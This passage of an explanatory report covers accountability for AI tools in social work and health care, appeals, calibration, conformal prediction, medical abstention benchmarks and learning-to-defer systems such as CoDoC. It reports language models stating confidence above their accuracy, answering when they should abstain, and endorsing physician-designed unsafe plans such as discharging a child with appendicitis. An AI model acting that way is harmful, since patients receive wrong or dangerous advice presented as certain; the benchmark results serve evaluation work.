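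Social workers have to correct all this. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that they assume full responsibility for what the tools produce, even though some know little about the risks. They do so despite a lack of training and guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). They may face professional or legal consequences for the software's mistakes, another example of the moral crumple zone, this time in a council rather than a hospital.

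Employers have paid more attention to the time the tools save. One social worker told the institute that team discussions were usually about how much time people had saved, and seldom about quality. One manager wanted to test whether staff could go from one home visit a day to two. If the extra visit takes up the time saved, staff will have twice as many notes to check and none of that time left to check them. However, some social workers used the time to build better relationships with the people they support, and a properly checked note may be better than one typed from memory late at night.

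Parker reports that the sector has no clear guidance on appropriate use, informed by regulators and professional bodies, and that councils can't compare the accuracy or bias of rival products. Social Work England's *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (2025), a literature review, calls for employers, developers, social workers and people with experience of social work to be involved from design through to evaluation. The principle is sound, but it doesn't help a social worker who has many notes to approve and little time. The institute asks for guidance with "clear accountability structures", and Parker proposes a national centre to test the tools.

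The person described in the note is often best placed to find an error, because they were there. UK data protection law lets people ask for a copy of their records and have inaccurate information corrected. Few will do so if they don't know that an AI wrote the note, or that the note exists. A council could send each person a copy soon after the visit, keep the recording until they have had time to reply, and pass any correction to everyone who has already used the note. This policy would need exceptions, for example where a violent partner would learn from the note what somebody had disclosed.

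### What makes an appeal worth having

Reasons are useful only if they are specific enough to dispute. Suppose Arkansas had written to Jacobs that she now belonged to a different resource group, which received 35 hours. Her son could only have replied that 35 hours were too few. If it had written that her hours fell because the assessor had recorded that she could turn over in bed by herself, he could have quickly shown that this was false. To write the second letter, the state would have needed to know which answer changed her hours, but it would not have needed to publish its code.

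When Medicare coverage of a nursing-home stay is ending, the home must give the patient notice, normally at least two days in advance. As UnitedHealth points out in its memorandum, patients get the detailed explanation only if they appeal. A frail patient must therefore decide whether to appeal before learning exactly why the insurer is ending coverage. Sending the explanation with the notice would take little extra work if, as the company says, a physician has already reviewed the individual case.

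In 1970 the US Supreme Court held in Goldberg v. Kelly that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, because a person who depends on them may have nothing to live on while waiting. Home care raises the same problem more immediately. If the state continues care during an appeal and wins, it has paid for some extra weeks, but a state that stops care and then loses can't make up for the care the person missed.

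An appeals process, even a fair one, helps only the people who use it. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, and that people appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Appeals reversed roughly 310,000 denials, while about 2.8 million went unchallenged. If one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong, that would be another 280,000 mistakes. People who have dementia, or who have no relative or lawyer to help them, are probably less likely to appeal.

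A regulator could look for these mistakes without waiting for anyone to complain. Independent clinicians could review a random sample of 400 unappealed denials from an insurer, enough to estimate its error rate to within about five percentage points. When an appeal exposes a fault in a tool, the agency or insurer should look for everyone else the fault affected and reopen their cases. Arkansas's error in handling cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people, most of whom had no way of knowing they had the same grounds for complaint.

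## How a system estimates that it may be wrong

Appeals and audits find a tool's mistakes after somebody has lost care or received the wrong treatment. If software attached a reliable estimate of uncertainty to each output, practitioners could check the least certain ones most carefully. Many tools already produce a number of this kind. The chest-pain tool might have given the woman a 4% risk of a heart attack, and a chatbot will give a confidence level if asked. The reliability of these numbers depends on how the developer obtained them and what kind of uncertainty they measure.

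### Three reasons for doubt

The case itself may be ambiguous, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Two patients can have the same symptoms, age, pulse and blood pressure, even though one is having a heart attack and the other has acid reflux. Adding more patients to the training data would not help, because those four facts don't distinguish the two conditions. A heart tracing might distinguish them.

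The training data may also contain too few similar cases. Heart attacks in women under 40 are rare, so records of 10,000 patients might include only a handful. The model's estimate for another woman under 40 would then depend heavily on the details of those few cases. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more examples would reduce it.

The input may lie outside what the tool was built for. A tool developed on adults may receive a nine-year-old's details, or a hospital may start recording blood pressure in different units. The software will usually return a score anyway, because nothing in the calculation prevents it.

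A single probability can't distinguish these situations. One way to separate the first two is to train five copies of a model, each on a different random sample of the data. If all five give a patient a 50% risk, their estimates imply that about half of similar patients had heart attacks, so the case is probably ambiguous. If they give 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the estimate depends on which patients each copy was trained on. For the nine-year-old, all five copies may give a similarly low risk and be wrong, because the training data included no children. The developer has to compare the input with the training data to detect that problem.

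### Measuring calibration

A tool is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the outputs it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Developers can't check this from one case, because each output is either right or wrong, so they have to group many cases.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The developer sorts the cases into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the cases:

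ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in band b, and n is the total. Suppose a tool has diagnosed 1,000 patients:

| Confidence | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 800 | 720 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 |

The error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The tool is overconfident in both bands, but much more so in the lower one, where the diagnoses a practitioner sees marked "70%" are right only half the time. The developer could correct this by displaying 90% instead of 95%, and 50% instead of 70%. If later patients resembled these, the error would fall to about zero without changing any diagnosis.

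### What a good average can hide

Suppose another tool diagnoses 1,000 patients, gives every diagnosis 90% confidence, and gets 900 right. Its calibration error is zero because its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But 20 of the patients have a rare disease, and the tool is right about only 8 of them, or 40%, compared with 892 of the other 980, or 91%. The patients with the rare disease therefore get diagnoses labelled "90%" that are wrong 60% of the time.

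A developer could report calibration separately for the rare disease, but 20 patients are too few for a precise figure. With 8 right out of 20, the tool's true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from about 22% to 61%. Even that range would be a useful warning, because it excludes 90%.

The problem also affects systems that withhold their least confident answers. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, a study of confidence in medical image models, cite research by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which calibration differed between conditions. Abstention then harmed patients with under-represented conditions, even though the overall calibration error looked small. A tool that is confidently wrong about a rare disease won't withhold those answers. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of language models' uncertainty estimates varied with the clinical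 specialty and the type of question, so a hospital shouldn't assume that good results in cardiology will hold in psychiatry.

A tool can also have a low calibration error when its confidence carries no information about individual patients. If it is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for everyone, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to find the wrong answers. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found something close to this in two models that answer questions about medical images. Their confidence clustered near their overall accuracy, which kept the calibration error low, but was much the same for right and wrong answers. A new training method separated right from wrong answers better, but slightly increased the calibration error.

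Buyers should therefore ask for a second figure, one that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common choice is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list, and makes the list long enough to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. For an error target of 10%, it works like this:

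1. The developer collects 99 past cases with known diagnoses, none of which the model trained on.
2. For each case, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. If the model gave it 0.80, the score is 0.20. A high score means that the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. The developer sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as the threshold, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
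4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose score is 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

Suppose the model gives a new patient a 0.50 probability of reflux, 0.30 of a heart attack, 0.12 of a strained muscle and 0.08 of a lung clot. The list contains reflux and heart attack, so the doctor sees the more dangerous possibility, which they might overlook if the software showed only its top answer. If the model had given reflux a probability of 0.93, the list would contain only reflux, so a longer list indicates more doubt.

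The method guarantees that the list contains the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time. The new patient's correct diagnosis also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. If this patient resembles the earlier 99, that score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. In at least 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the diagnosis appears on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the lists will be longer.

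The 90% guarantee depends on new patients resembling the old ones. If a developer collects the 99 cases in an outpatient clinic and a hospital then uses the tool in its emergency department, the lists may contain the right answer much less than 90% of the time. Tang and Chen cite research by Mehrtens and colleagues (2023) showing that, when clinical data change, conformal guarantees are weaker than they appear. Patients and equipment also change within one hospital, so somebody has to keep checking the rate after the tool goes into use.

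Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all patients. The lists could contain the right answer for 91% of patients with common diseases but only 40% of those with a rare one. The developer can set a separate threshold for each group, but if a group has fewer than nine past cases, the method can meet a 10% error target only by listing every diagnosis.

The guarantee doesn't apply to the short lists on their own either. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a list with one diagnosis, which is correct for 510 of them. The other 400 get longer lists, 390 of which include the correct diagnosis. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 lists include the correct diagnosis, which meets the 90% guarantee, but the single diagnoses are right only 85% of the time. A doctor who read a one-item list as "90% certain" would be overconfident about the patients who seem to need the least checking.

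### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier usually divides a total probability of 100% among the answers it was trained to give. If somebody gives a chest X-ray tool a picture of a foot, the tool must still divide that probability among lung diseases, and may well assign most of it to one of them. Low confidence is therefore an unreliable sign of an unfamiliar input. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, described the same problem in language models to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The models Lange's team tested made fluent recommendations for patients in contexts absent from the models' training data, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case.

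The simplest protection is to check the input before the model runs. Software can reject an age outside the approved range, a blood pressure that is impossible in the expected units, or the wrong kind of scan. The retinal screening system IDx-DR, for example, rejects blurred photographs instead of grading them. These checks need little computation and are easy to explain to staff, but they catch only problems the developer thought of.

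More general methods measure how far an input is from the training data. A neural network converts each scan into a long list of numbers before it produces a diagnosis, and scans in which it detects similar features have similar lists. The developer stores the lists for the training scans. The system then measures how far a new scan's list is from the nearest stored ones and flags the scan if the distance exceeds a cutoff. Developers can also train a second program to compress ordinary scans and rebuild them. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar scans badly, so a large error serves as a warning.

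Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 scans a year through a tool meant for adults, and 50 of them are children's scans sent by mistake. The developer has set the detector's cutoff so that it flags 1% of adult scans, and it catches 40 of the 50 children's scans. About 100 of the roughly 140 flags would then be false alarms, and ten children would still get a result from a tool that nobody had tested on children.

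An unfamiliar input doesn't always produce a wrong answer. A new scanner may make every image slightly sharper and set off hundreds of warnings while the diagnoses remain as good as before. It is more dangerous when an input looks familiar but the answer is wrong. For example, if a patient takes a new drug that interferes with a blood test, a tool with no field for that drug may not flag anything unusual. Doctronic's software has the same weakness when a patient's kidney results are missing. Measuring how far an input is from the training data will not reveal the problem if the patient's facts are wrong or incomplete.

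### How language models express confidence

Language models offer three main sources of confidence estimates, and none requires training a new model.

**Token probabilities.** A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. In a multiple-choice question, a developer can read off the probability of each option's letter. Free text is harder because the same answer can be worded in different ways. If the model gives 0.45 to "heart attack" and 0.40 to "myocardial infarction", it gives 0.85 to one diagnosis, but either phrase alone looks doubtful. Some companies also withhold the probabilities. According to *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI doesn't release them for its reasoning models.

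Where the figures are available, they can help predict whether an answer is correct. In *TCMQA* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine, answers that a model favoured by a wider margin were more often correct in every model family. But the same margin corresponded to different levels of accuracy in different models, so a hospital that changed models couldn't keep its old cutoff.

**Stated confidence.** A user can ask any chatbot how sure it is, but the reply is generated text, like a model's written reasoning, and may not match the probabilities behind the answer. The model may also fail to give a usable figure. Tang and Chen trained an image model to give short answers, and when they asked it to add its confidence, none of its 726 replies contained a usable figure.

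**Agreement across repeated answers.** A developer can put the same question to a model ten times, with some randomness in how it picks each word, and group the answers that mean the same thing. If eight say "heart attack" and two say "reflux", the agreement is 80%. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues developed a version to detect invented answers, in which a language model does the grouping. The method handles differences in wording and works without token probabilities, but it multiplies the computation needed. It also can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as an outdated dose learned from its training data.

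Asking several different models, as in the study of traffic-light warnings, can expose some of those consistent errors, unless the models learned the same mistake from similar text.

The stated confidence of some recent models matches their accuracy better than that of earlier ones. On medical questions, *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that GPT-5 was slightly underconfident and GPT-4o was overconfident, while a Mistral model's confidence was close to 100% even though it was right about half the time. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test, the calibration error was 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than either but slightly worse calibrated, at 0.086, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an error of 0.344. A human tester had the lowest error.

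Newer models are not always better calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on questions outside medicine. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. It put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, from 90 to 100%, so its confidence scores do little to distinguish the doubtful ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

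The way companies train chatbots may be part of the cause. Tang and Chen cite research showing that training models to follow instructions raises their confidence faster than their accuracy.

### MedAbstain

A model that estimates its uncertainty well could still answer every question. Machcha and colleagues built a test called MedAbstain to find out whether language models abstain when they should. They took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and from a private collection called AMBOSS. Each question came in four versions, with or without its most informative fact and with or without an option to abstain. They tested more than 20 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1.

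These are some of the results on MedQA when models answered directly, without worked examples or written reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Abstained, all facts present | Abstained, key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 3% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 38% | 49% |

GPT-4.1, the most accurate model, never abstained, even though removing the key fact cut its accuracy to 69%. Qwen2.5 7B abstained often but not very selectively, since it also declined to answer 38% of the complete questions.

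The researchers also had human reviewers judge a sample of answers from Qwen models. For 38 of 49 questions with a fact removed, the reviewers thought a clinician would have abstained, asked for more information or ordered a test. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 questions and on 2 of the other 11.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that an explicit option to abstain increases uncertainty and abstention far more than missing information does, and that larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning help little. The first conclusion follows partly from the study's design. A model can't choose to abstain without the option, and the study measured uncertainty by the length of conformal lists of answers, which can be longer when there is an extra option.

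GPT-4.1 was an exception to that pattern. Its conformal lists averaged 1.9 answers for the original questions, 2.0 with the option to abstain and 2.7 with the key fact missing, so its probabilities reflected the missing fact even though it never abstained. A developer could therefore have separate software check the probabilities and withhold doubtful answers, instead of relying on the model to abstain.

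The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the zeros. The basic prompt stated that one option was correct and asked the model to "make your best effort and select the correct answer". A model that follows instructions well would therefore be less likely to abstain.

### Newer models and the wording of the option

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed this ambiguity by telling models to abstain if no option was appropriate. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 on two sets of exam questions, and deleted the correct option from half the questions. The models still chose a wrong option in 53% to 82% of those cases.

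A longer prompt that encouraged caution reduced the average from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most on MedQA, from 75% to 29%, but became less accurate on questions that did have a right answer. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. This is consistent with MedAbstain's finding that prompting helped little, because its prompts added examples or asked for reasoning and didn't tell the model when to abstain.

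Exam questions with no right answer are artificial, so Handler and colleagues also used realistic conversations, which other language models graded. When a patient left out important details, the models gave specific guidance too early in 73% to 96% of cases if nothing sounded dangerous, but in only 5% to 36% if the problem sounded urgent. They responded much better to signs of danger than to missing information. This is a serious weakness in triage, because a heart attack can begin with an ache that seems minor.

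No model was the most cautious on every test. Claude Opus 4.7 chose a wrong option more often than the other models on the exam questions, but it was the least likely to go along with questions that physicians had designed to provoke unsafe advice. It still went along with 59% of them. One such question described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 endorsed the plan, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

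The wording of the option to abstain also affects how often a model chooses it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions whose correct answer had been replaced with some form of abstention. On difficult real cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" just over half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. The last wording is closest to asking a practitioner for help, so a developer who relies on a model to request help may get fewer requests than they would expect from the model's score on a "None of the above" test.

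When Guo and colleagues offered "I don't know" alongside "None of the above", GPT-5.2 chose it in fewer than 1% of cases. Adding the option increased the number of wrong answers in some models, but the effect was inconsistent. For GPT-5.2, wrong answers rose by three percentage points on the real cases and fell by two on MedQA. MedAbstain advises providing an explicit option, which is necessary, but a developer also has to test its exact wording with the particular model and type of question.

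Two other tests had similar results. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models rarely abstained even when the question itself was hidden. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested models on psychiatric cases presented in stages and found that the most accurate models still diagnosed too early. Models specialised in medicine did no better, and prompting models to be cautious mostly replaced premature diagnoses with needless abstention.

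### OmniMed-Jev

Tang and Chen tried changing what the model produces. Most medical language models write their diagnosis as text, and any probability has to be worked out from the tokens afterwards. OmniMed-Jev receives an image together with a list of possible answers, and outputs a probability for each answer. Its training rewards it for putting a high probability on the correct one. The researchers compared it with a text-generating model built from the same base model, MedGemma 1.5, and trained on the same images:

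| Task | Calibration error, text model | Calibration error, OmniMed-Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Measurements, such as heart function | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The two models did the tasks about equally well, except that the text model counted cells slightly better. OmniMed-Jev therefore adds evidence that developers can greatly improve calibration without a more accurate model.

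The largest improvements are less impressive than they look. To measure the text model's confidence about X-rays, the researchers asked it a yes-or-no question about each finding, although they had trained it to write a list. It got 52% of those questions right, compared with 94% for OmniMed-Jev, which had trained on that kind of question. In counting, the correct number never had the highest probability among those the researchers reconstructed for the text model. Image classification is the fairest comparison, and there the error fell by about two-thirds.

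The low calibration error on X-rays is also weak evidence that OmniMed-Jev detects disease well. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, so a model can be right, and well calibrated, on the great majority of questions while missing much of the disease. On a measure that penalises both missed and false findings, OmniMed-Jev scored 0.56, and a program that reported no findings for anyone would have scored 0.52. Tang and Chen didn't measure calibration for each finding separately.

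The new design also did not make the model good at recognising that no listed answer was right. When the researchers removed the correct answer, the model usually moved to its second choice. When they added "none" to the list, the model gave that option an average probability of 0.40 in cases it got right and 0.17 in cases it got wrong. The researchers had intended the reverse and could not explain the result. All the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the study doesn't show how reliable the probabilities would be at another hospital. A hospital using such a model would still need a separate check for unfamiliar scans.

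## How a system chooses between answering and deferring

When a case is doubtful, a system can give its most likely answer or defer, which means withholding the answer and passing the case to a named person or role. Even a well-calibrated probability is not enough to decide which is better, because the choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how much of a burden it is to involve a person.

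### Chow's rule

Under the standard rule, a system should answer only when the expected loss from an error is lower than the loss from deferring. C. K. Chow published the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition.

In the simplest version, every error carries a penalty of 1 and every deferral a penalty of c. If the most likely answer has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer when p is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers only if one answer has a probability above 80%. It answers whether that probability is 88% or 96%.

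In care, the two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Suppose a missed disease costs 20, a false alarm costs 1, a referral to a doctor costs 0.5 and a correct answer costs nothing. If the probability of disease is p, the system has three options:

- **Answer "well".** This is wrong with probability p, so it costs 20p on average.
- **Answer "ill".** This is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it costs 1 − p on average.
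- **Defer.** This costs 0.5 whatever p is.

Answering "well" has a lower expected loss than deferring when 20p is less than 0.5, which means p is below 2.5%. Answering "ill" has a lower expected loss when 1 − p is less than 0.5, which means p is above 50%. The system defers when p is between 2.5% and 50%.

Suppose the chest-pain tool estimated the woman's risk of a heart attack at 4%. With these values, the expected loss would be 0.8 for answering "well", 0.96 for "ill" and 0.5 for a referral, so the tool would pass her to a doctor. If it couldn't defer, it would answer "well" for any risk below one in 21, or 4.8%, and she would stay in the slow queue. The option to defer would change her care without improving the tool's estimate of her risk.

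The system would never defer if the loss assigned to a referral were above about 0.95. At a risk of 4.8%, both answers have an expected loss of about 0.95, and at any other risk one of them has a lower expected loss.

Doctors reason similarly about tests. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains a model that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described in 1980, in which a doctor rules out a disease if its probability is below one threshold, treats it if the probability is above a higher one, and investigates further in between.

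*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probability estimates are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each diagnosis. If a tool reports a 2% risk for patients whose true risk is 6%, it will answer "well" at an expected loss of 1.2 per patient, more than twice the loss from referring them.

### Who should set the costs

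The penalties of 20 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral are value judgements. For 1,000 people who each have a 2% risk, referring them all would carry a total penalty of 500. Answering "well" for them all would miss 20 ill people, for a total penalty of 400. That is lower, so under the rule those 20 go without a referral and the other 980 avoid an appointment they don't need. Someone who thought a missed disease was 50 times as bad as a false alarm would refer all 1,000.

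Small changes to the costs move the thresholds a long way:

| Missed disease | False alarm | Referral | Answers "well" below | Answers "ill" above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 1% | 50% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 75% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 1% | 80% |

A published threshold implies a judgement of this kind even when nobody has written the harms down. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* works through an example for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancer. It scores the harm of a missed cancer at 95, a treated cancer at 15 and an unnecessary intervention at 5. Treating a cancer therefore avoids 80 units of harm, 16 times the harm of an unnecessary intervention, and doctors should intervene when the risk is above 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. A hospital that intervenes only above 20% is in effect judging that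 treating a cancer avoids only four times the harm of an unnecessary intervention.

Several groups could set these numbers. The guideline panel in *Application of GRADE* asked its own members how sure they would need to be before ruling a milk allergy in or out. The health system in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* shows its clinical team how many alerts a tool would raise at several thresholds, how many of those alerts would be correct and how many cases the tool would catch. The team then chooses a threshold, based partly on how many alerts it can handle. Patients may disagree with either group. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the right threshold for treatment depends on how clinicians and informed patients weigh the treatment's risks and benefits, and that experts have not agreed on how to find that threshold.

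A developer is badly placed to choose the threshold for deferring, because it doesn't know how long a referral takes at each hospital. The hospital knows this but has a conflict of interest, since it pays for referrals while patients suffer the missed diseases. It would be fair for a panel of patients and clinicians to decide how heavily to weigh each of the two errors, and for the hospital to set and publish the cost of a referral. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI provides an opportunity to make such values explicit instead of leaving them to professionals alone. But a developer can easily waste this opportunity by shipping a default threshold that nobody at the hospital examines.

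### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers itself. Requiring the system to be more confident before it answers usually reduces errors among its answers, but also reduces coverage. Researchers plot this trade-off as an accuracy–reject curve, which shows accuracy on the answered cases at each rate of deferral. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that both ends of the curve are useless in practice. A system that answers every case makes too many errors, and one that answers very few saves almost no work.

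Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, tested whether a language model could predict which anti-seizure drugs a doctor would prescribe to a child in Uganda. They used clinic notes from two groups of 332 and 367 patients. General-purpose models did poorly at first, partly because they followed Western prescribing habits.

The researchers adapted an open model from OpenAI, without retraining it, using records from 50 patients in the first group. One copy of the model suggested drugs, a second compared the suggestions with the doctor's prescription, and a third turned recurring mistakes into written instructions. After 15 rounds, they kept the five sets of instructions that had performed best on other patients. The system's confidence in a prescription depends on how many of the five sets lead the model to suggest it,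 how highly it ranks under each, and how well each set performed.

| Visits the system answers | Agreement with the doctor, first group | Agreement with the doctor, second group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

The confidence score separates easy cases from hard ones well. In the less confident half of cases, the system must have agreed with the doctor only about 50% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second.

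### Why the epilepsy thresholds are not ready for a clinic

A doctor with one child in the room needs a fixed cutoff, such as "answer if confidence is at least 0.85". According to the abstract of the epilepsy study, the system "can auto-handle the most confident half of cases at 95% precision". A clinic could not do this, because it would know which visits were in the most confident half only after all of them had taken place.

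At a cutoff of 0.85, the system answered 56% of visits in both groups, but it disagreed with the doctor in 14% of its answers in the first group and 8% in the second. A clinic that chose this cutoff from the second group's results, and then treated patients like those in the first, would see nearly twice as many disagreements as it expected.

Rajesh and colleagues also chose the cutoffs on the same patients they used to report the results. This is a reasonable way to show the trade-off, but it may make a particular cutoff look better than it would on new patients. If a team tries ten cutoffs and picks the one with the fewest errors, part of that cutoff's success is probably luck. The team should choose a cutoff on one set of patients and then measure its errors, without changing it, on another. The researchers accept that a clinic would have to choose its cutoff before use, keep checking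 it as its patients change, and arrange for someone to review the deferred cases.

Agreement with the doctor is also a limited measure of success. A doctor may prescribe a second-choice drug because the pharmacy has run out of the first or the family can't afford it, and a system that learns to copy that choice may recommend the second-choice drug even when the better one is available. The paper's statement on responsible use requires a clinician to oversee every recommendation, which rules out the automatic handling described in its abstract.

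### Learning to defer

Patient outcomes depend on how well staff decide the deferred cases, as well as on the tool's accuracy on the cases it answers. Suppose one tool answers 400 of 1,000 cases with 98% accuracy, and another answers 900 with 95% accuracy. The first makes 8 errors and the second makes 45. If staff get 94% of the deferred cases right, the total is 44 errors with the first tool and 51 with the second. If staff get only 80% right, the totals are 128 and 65, and the second tool is much safer.

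Chow's rule gives every deferral the same cost, as if the person were equally good at every case. Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, also estimates how likely the person is to be right about each one. Training aims to make this average as small as possible:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here x is the information about a case, y is the correct answer, h(x) is the system's answer and m is the human's. The deferral rule r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E means the average over all cases. The formula counts the system's errors on the cases it answers and the human's errors on the cases it defers.

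To minimise this loss, a system should defer whenever the human's chance of being right about the case is at least as high as its own. A system that is 90% sure should defer to a specialist who is right about 95% of such cases, and one that is 60% sure should answer if the available doctor is right about only 50%. A developer can also weight some errors more heavily than others, or add a penalty for using the human's time.

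The loss is hard to minimise directly, because it counts errors and most small adjustments to a model leave the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a practical substitute, which treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total probability, q, among the diagnoses and "defer", and training minimises

−log q(y) − 1{m = y} × log q(defer)

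The first term rewards the model for putting probability on the correct diagnosis. The second rewards it for putting probability on "defer", but only in cases the human got right.

Suppose that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have reflux, 30% have a heart attack, and doctors diagnose 80% of these patients correctly. An ideally trained model would divide its probability in the ratio 70 : 30 : 80, giving 39% to reflux, 17% to a heart attack and 44% to "defer". It would defer, which is right because doctors are correct 80% of the time and an answer of "reflux" would be correct only 70% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this works in general if the model is flexible enough and has enough data. Real models are more limited, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that with early losses of this kind, training is not guaranteed to find a perfect combination of answers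 and deferrals, even when the chosen type of model can represent one.

For every past case, the method needs the information the system would have had, the correct answer, and the human's own answer. Hospitals often lack the human's own answer because their records contain a final decision that may reflect a colleague's opinion or the AI's advice. A hospital that records each clinician's first decision, as in the audit of 400 cases, would have usable data.

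Training the model and its deferral rule together lets the system specialise. If doctors are excellent at one group of cases, training can focus the model on the others. This is efficient while doctors are available, but it may leave the model very poor at the cases it would normally defer. A hospital that later switched off deferral to save money would get worse answers on those cases than an ordinary diagnostic tool would give.

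### CoDoC and breast screening

The best-known medical system of this type is CoDoC, which researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023. It works with an existing diagnostic tool that the hospital can't alter. CoDoC uses only the tool's confidence score, as Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) explain in the preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. From past cases, it estimates how often the tool and the clinicians were right at each score, and it defers to clinicians in the range where they did better. It pools evidence from nearby scores, which helps when the records contain few cancers.

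The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two people normally read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

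Specificity is the share of people without the disease who correctly test negative. The sensitivities look low because they are calculated over every cancer doctors confirmed within 39 months, including some that may not have been visible on the mammogram.

When set to reduce false alarms, CoDoC lowered the number of women recalled for more tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and the number of readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. False positives fell by 25% according to the abstract, but by about 20%, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%, when calculated from the specificities in the table.

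On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved only three of five commercial tools that screen for tuberculosis. For the two best tools, the researchers found almost no gain even when they fitted the deferral rule to the test cases, which should have made it look as good as possible. If a tool's confidence doesn't help identify the cases where a clinician would do better, no rule based on that confidence can improve on the tool.

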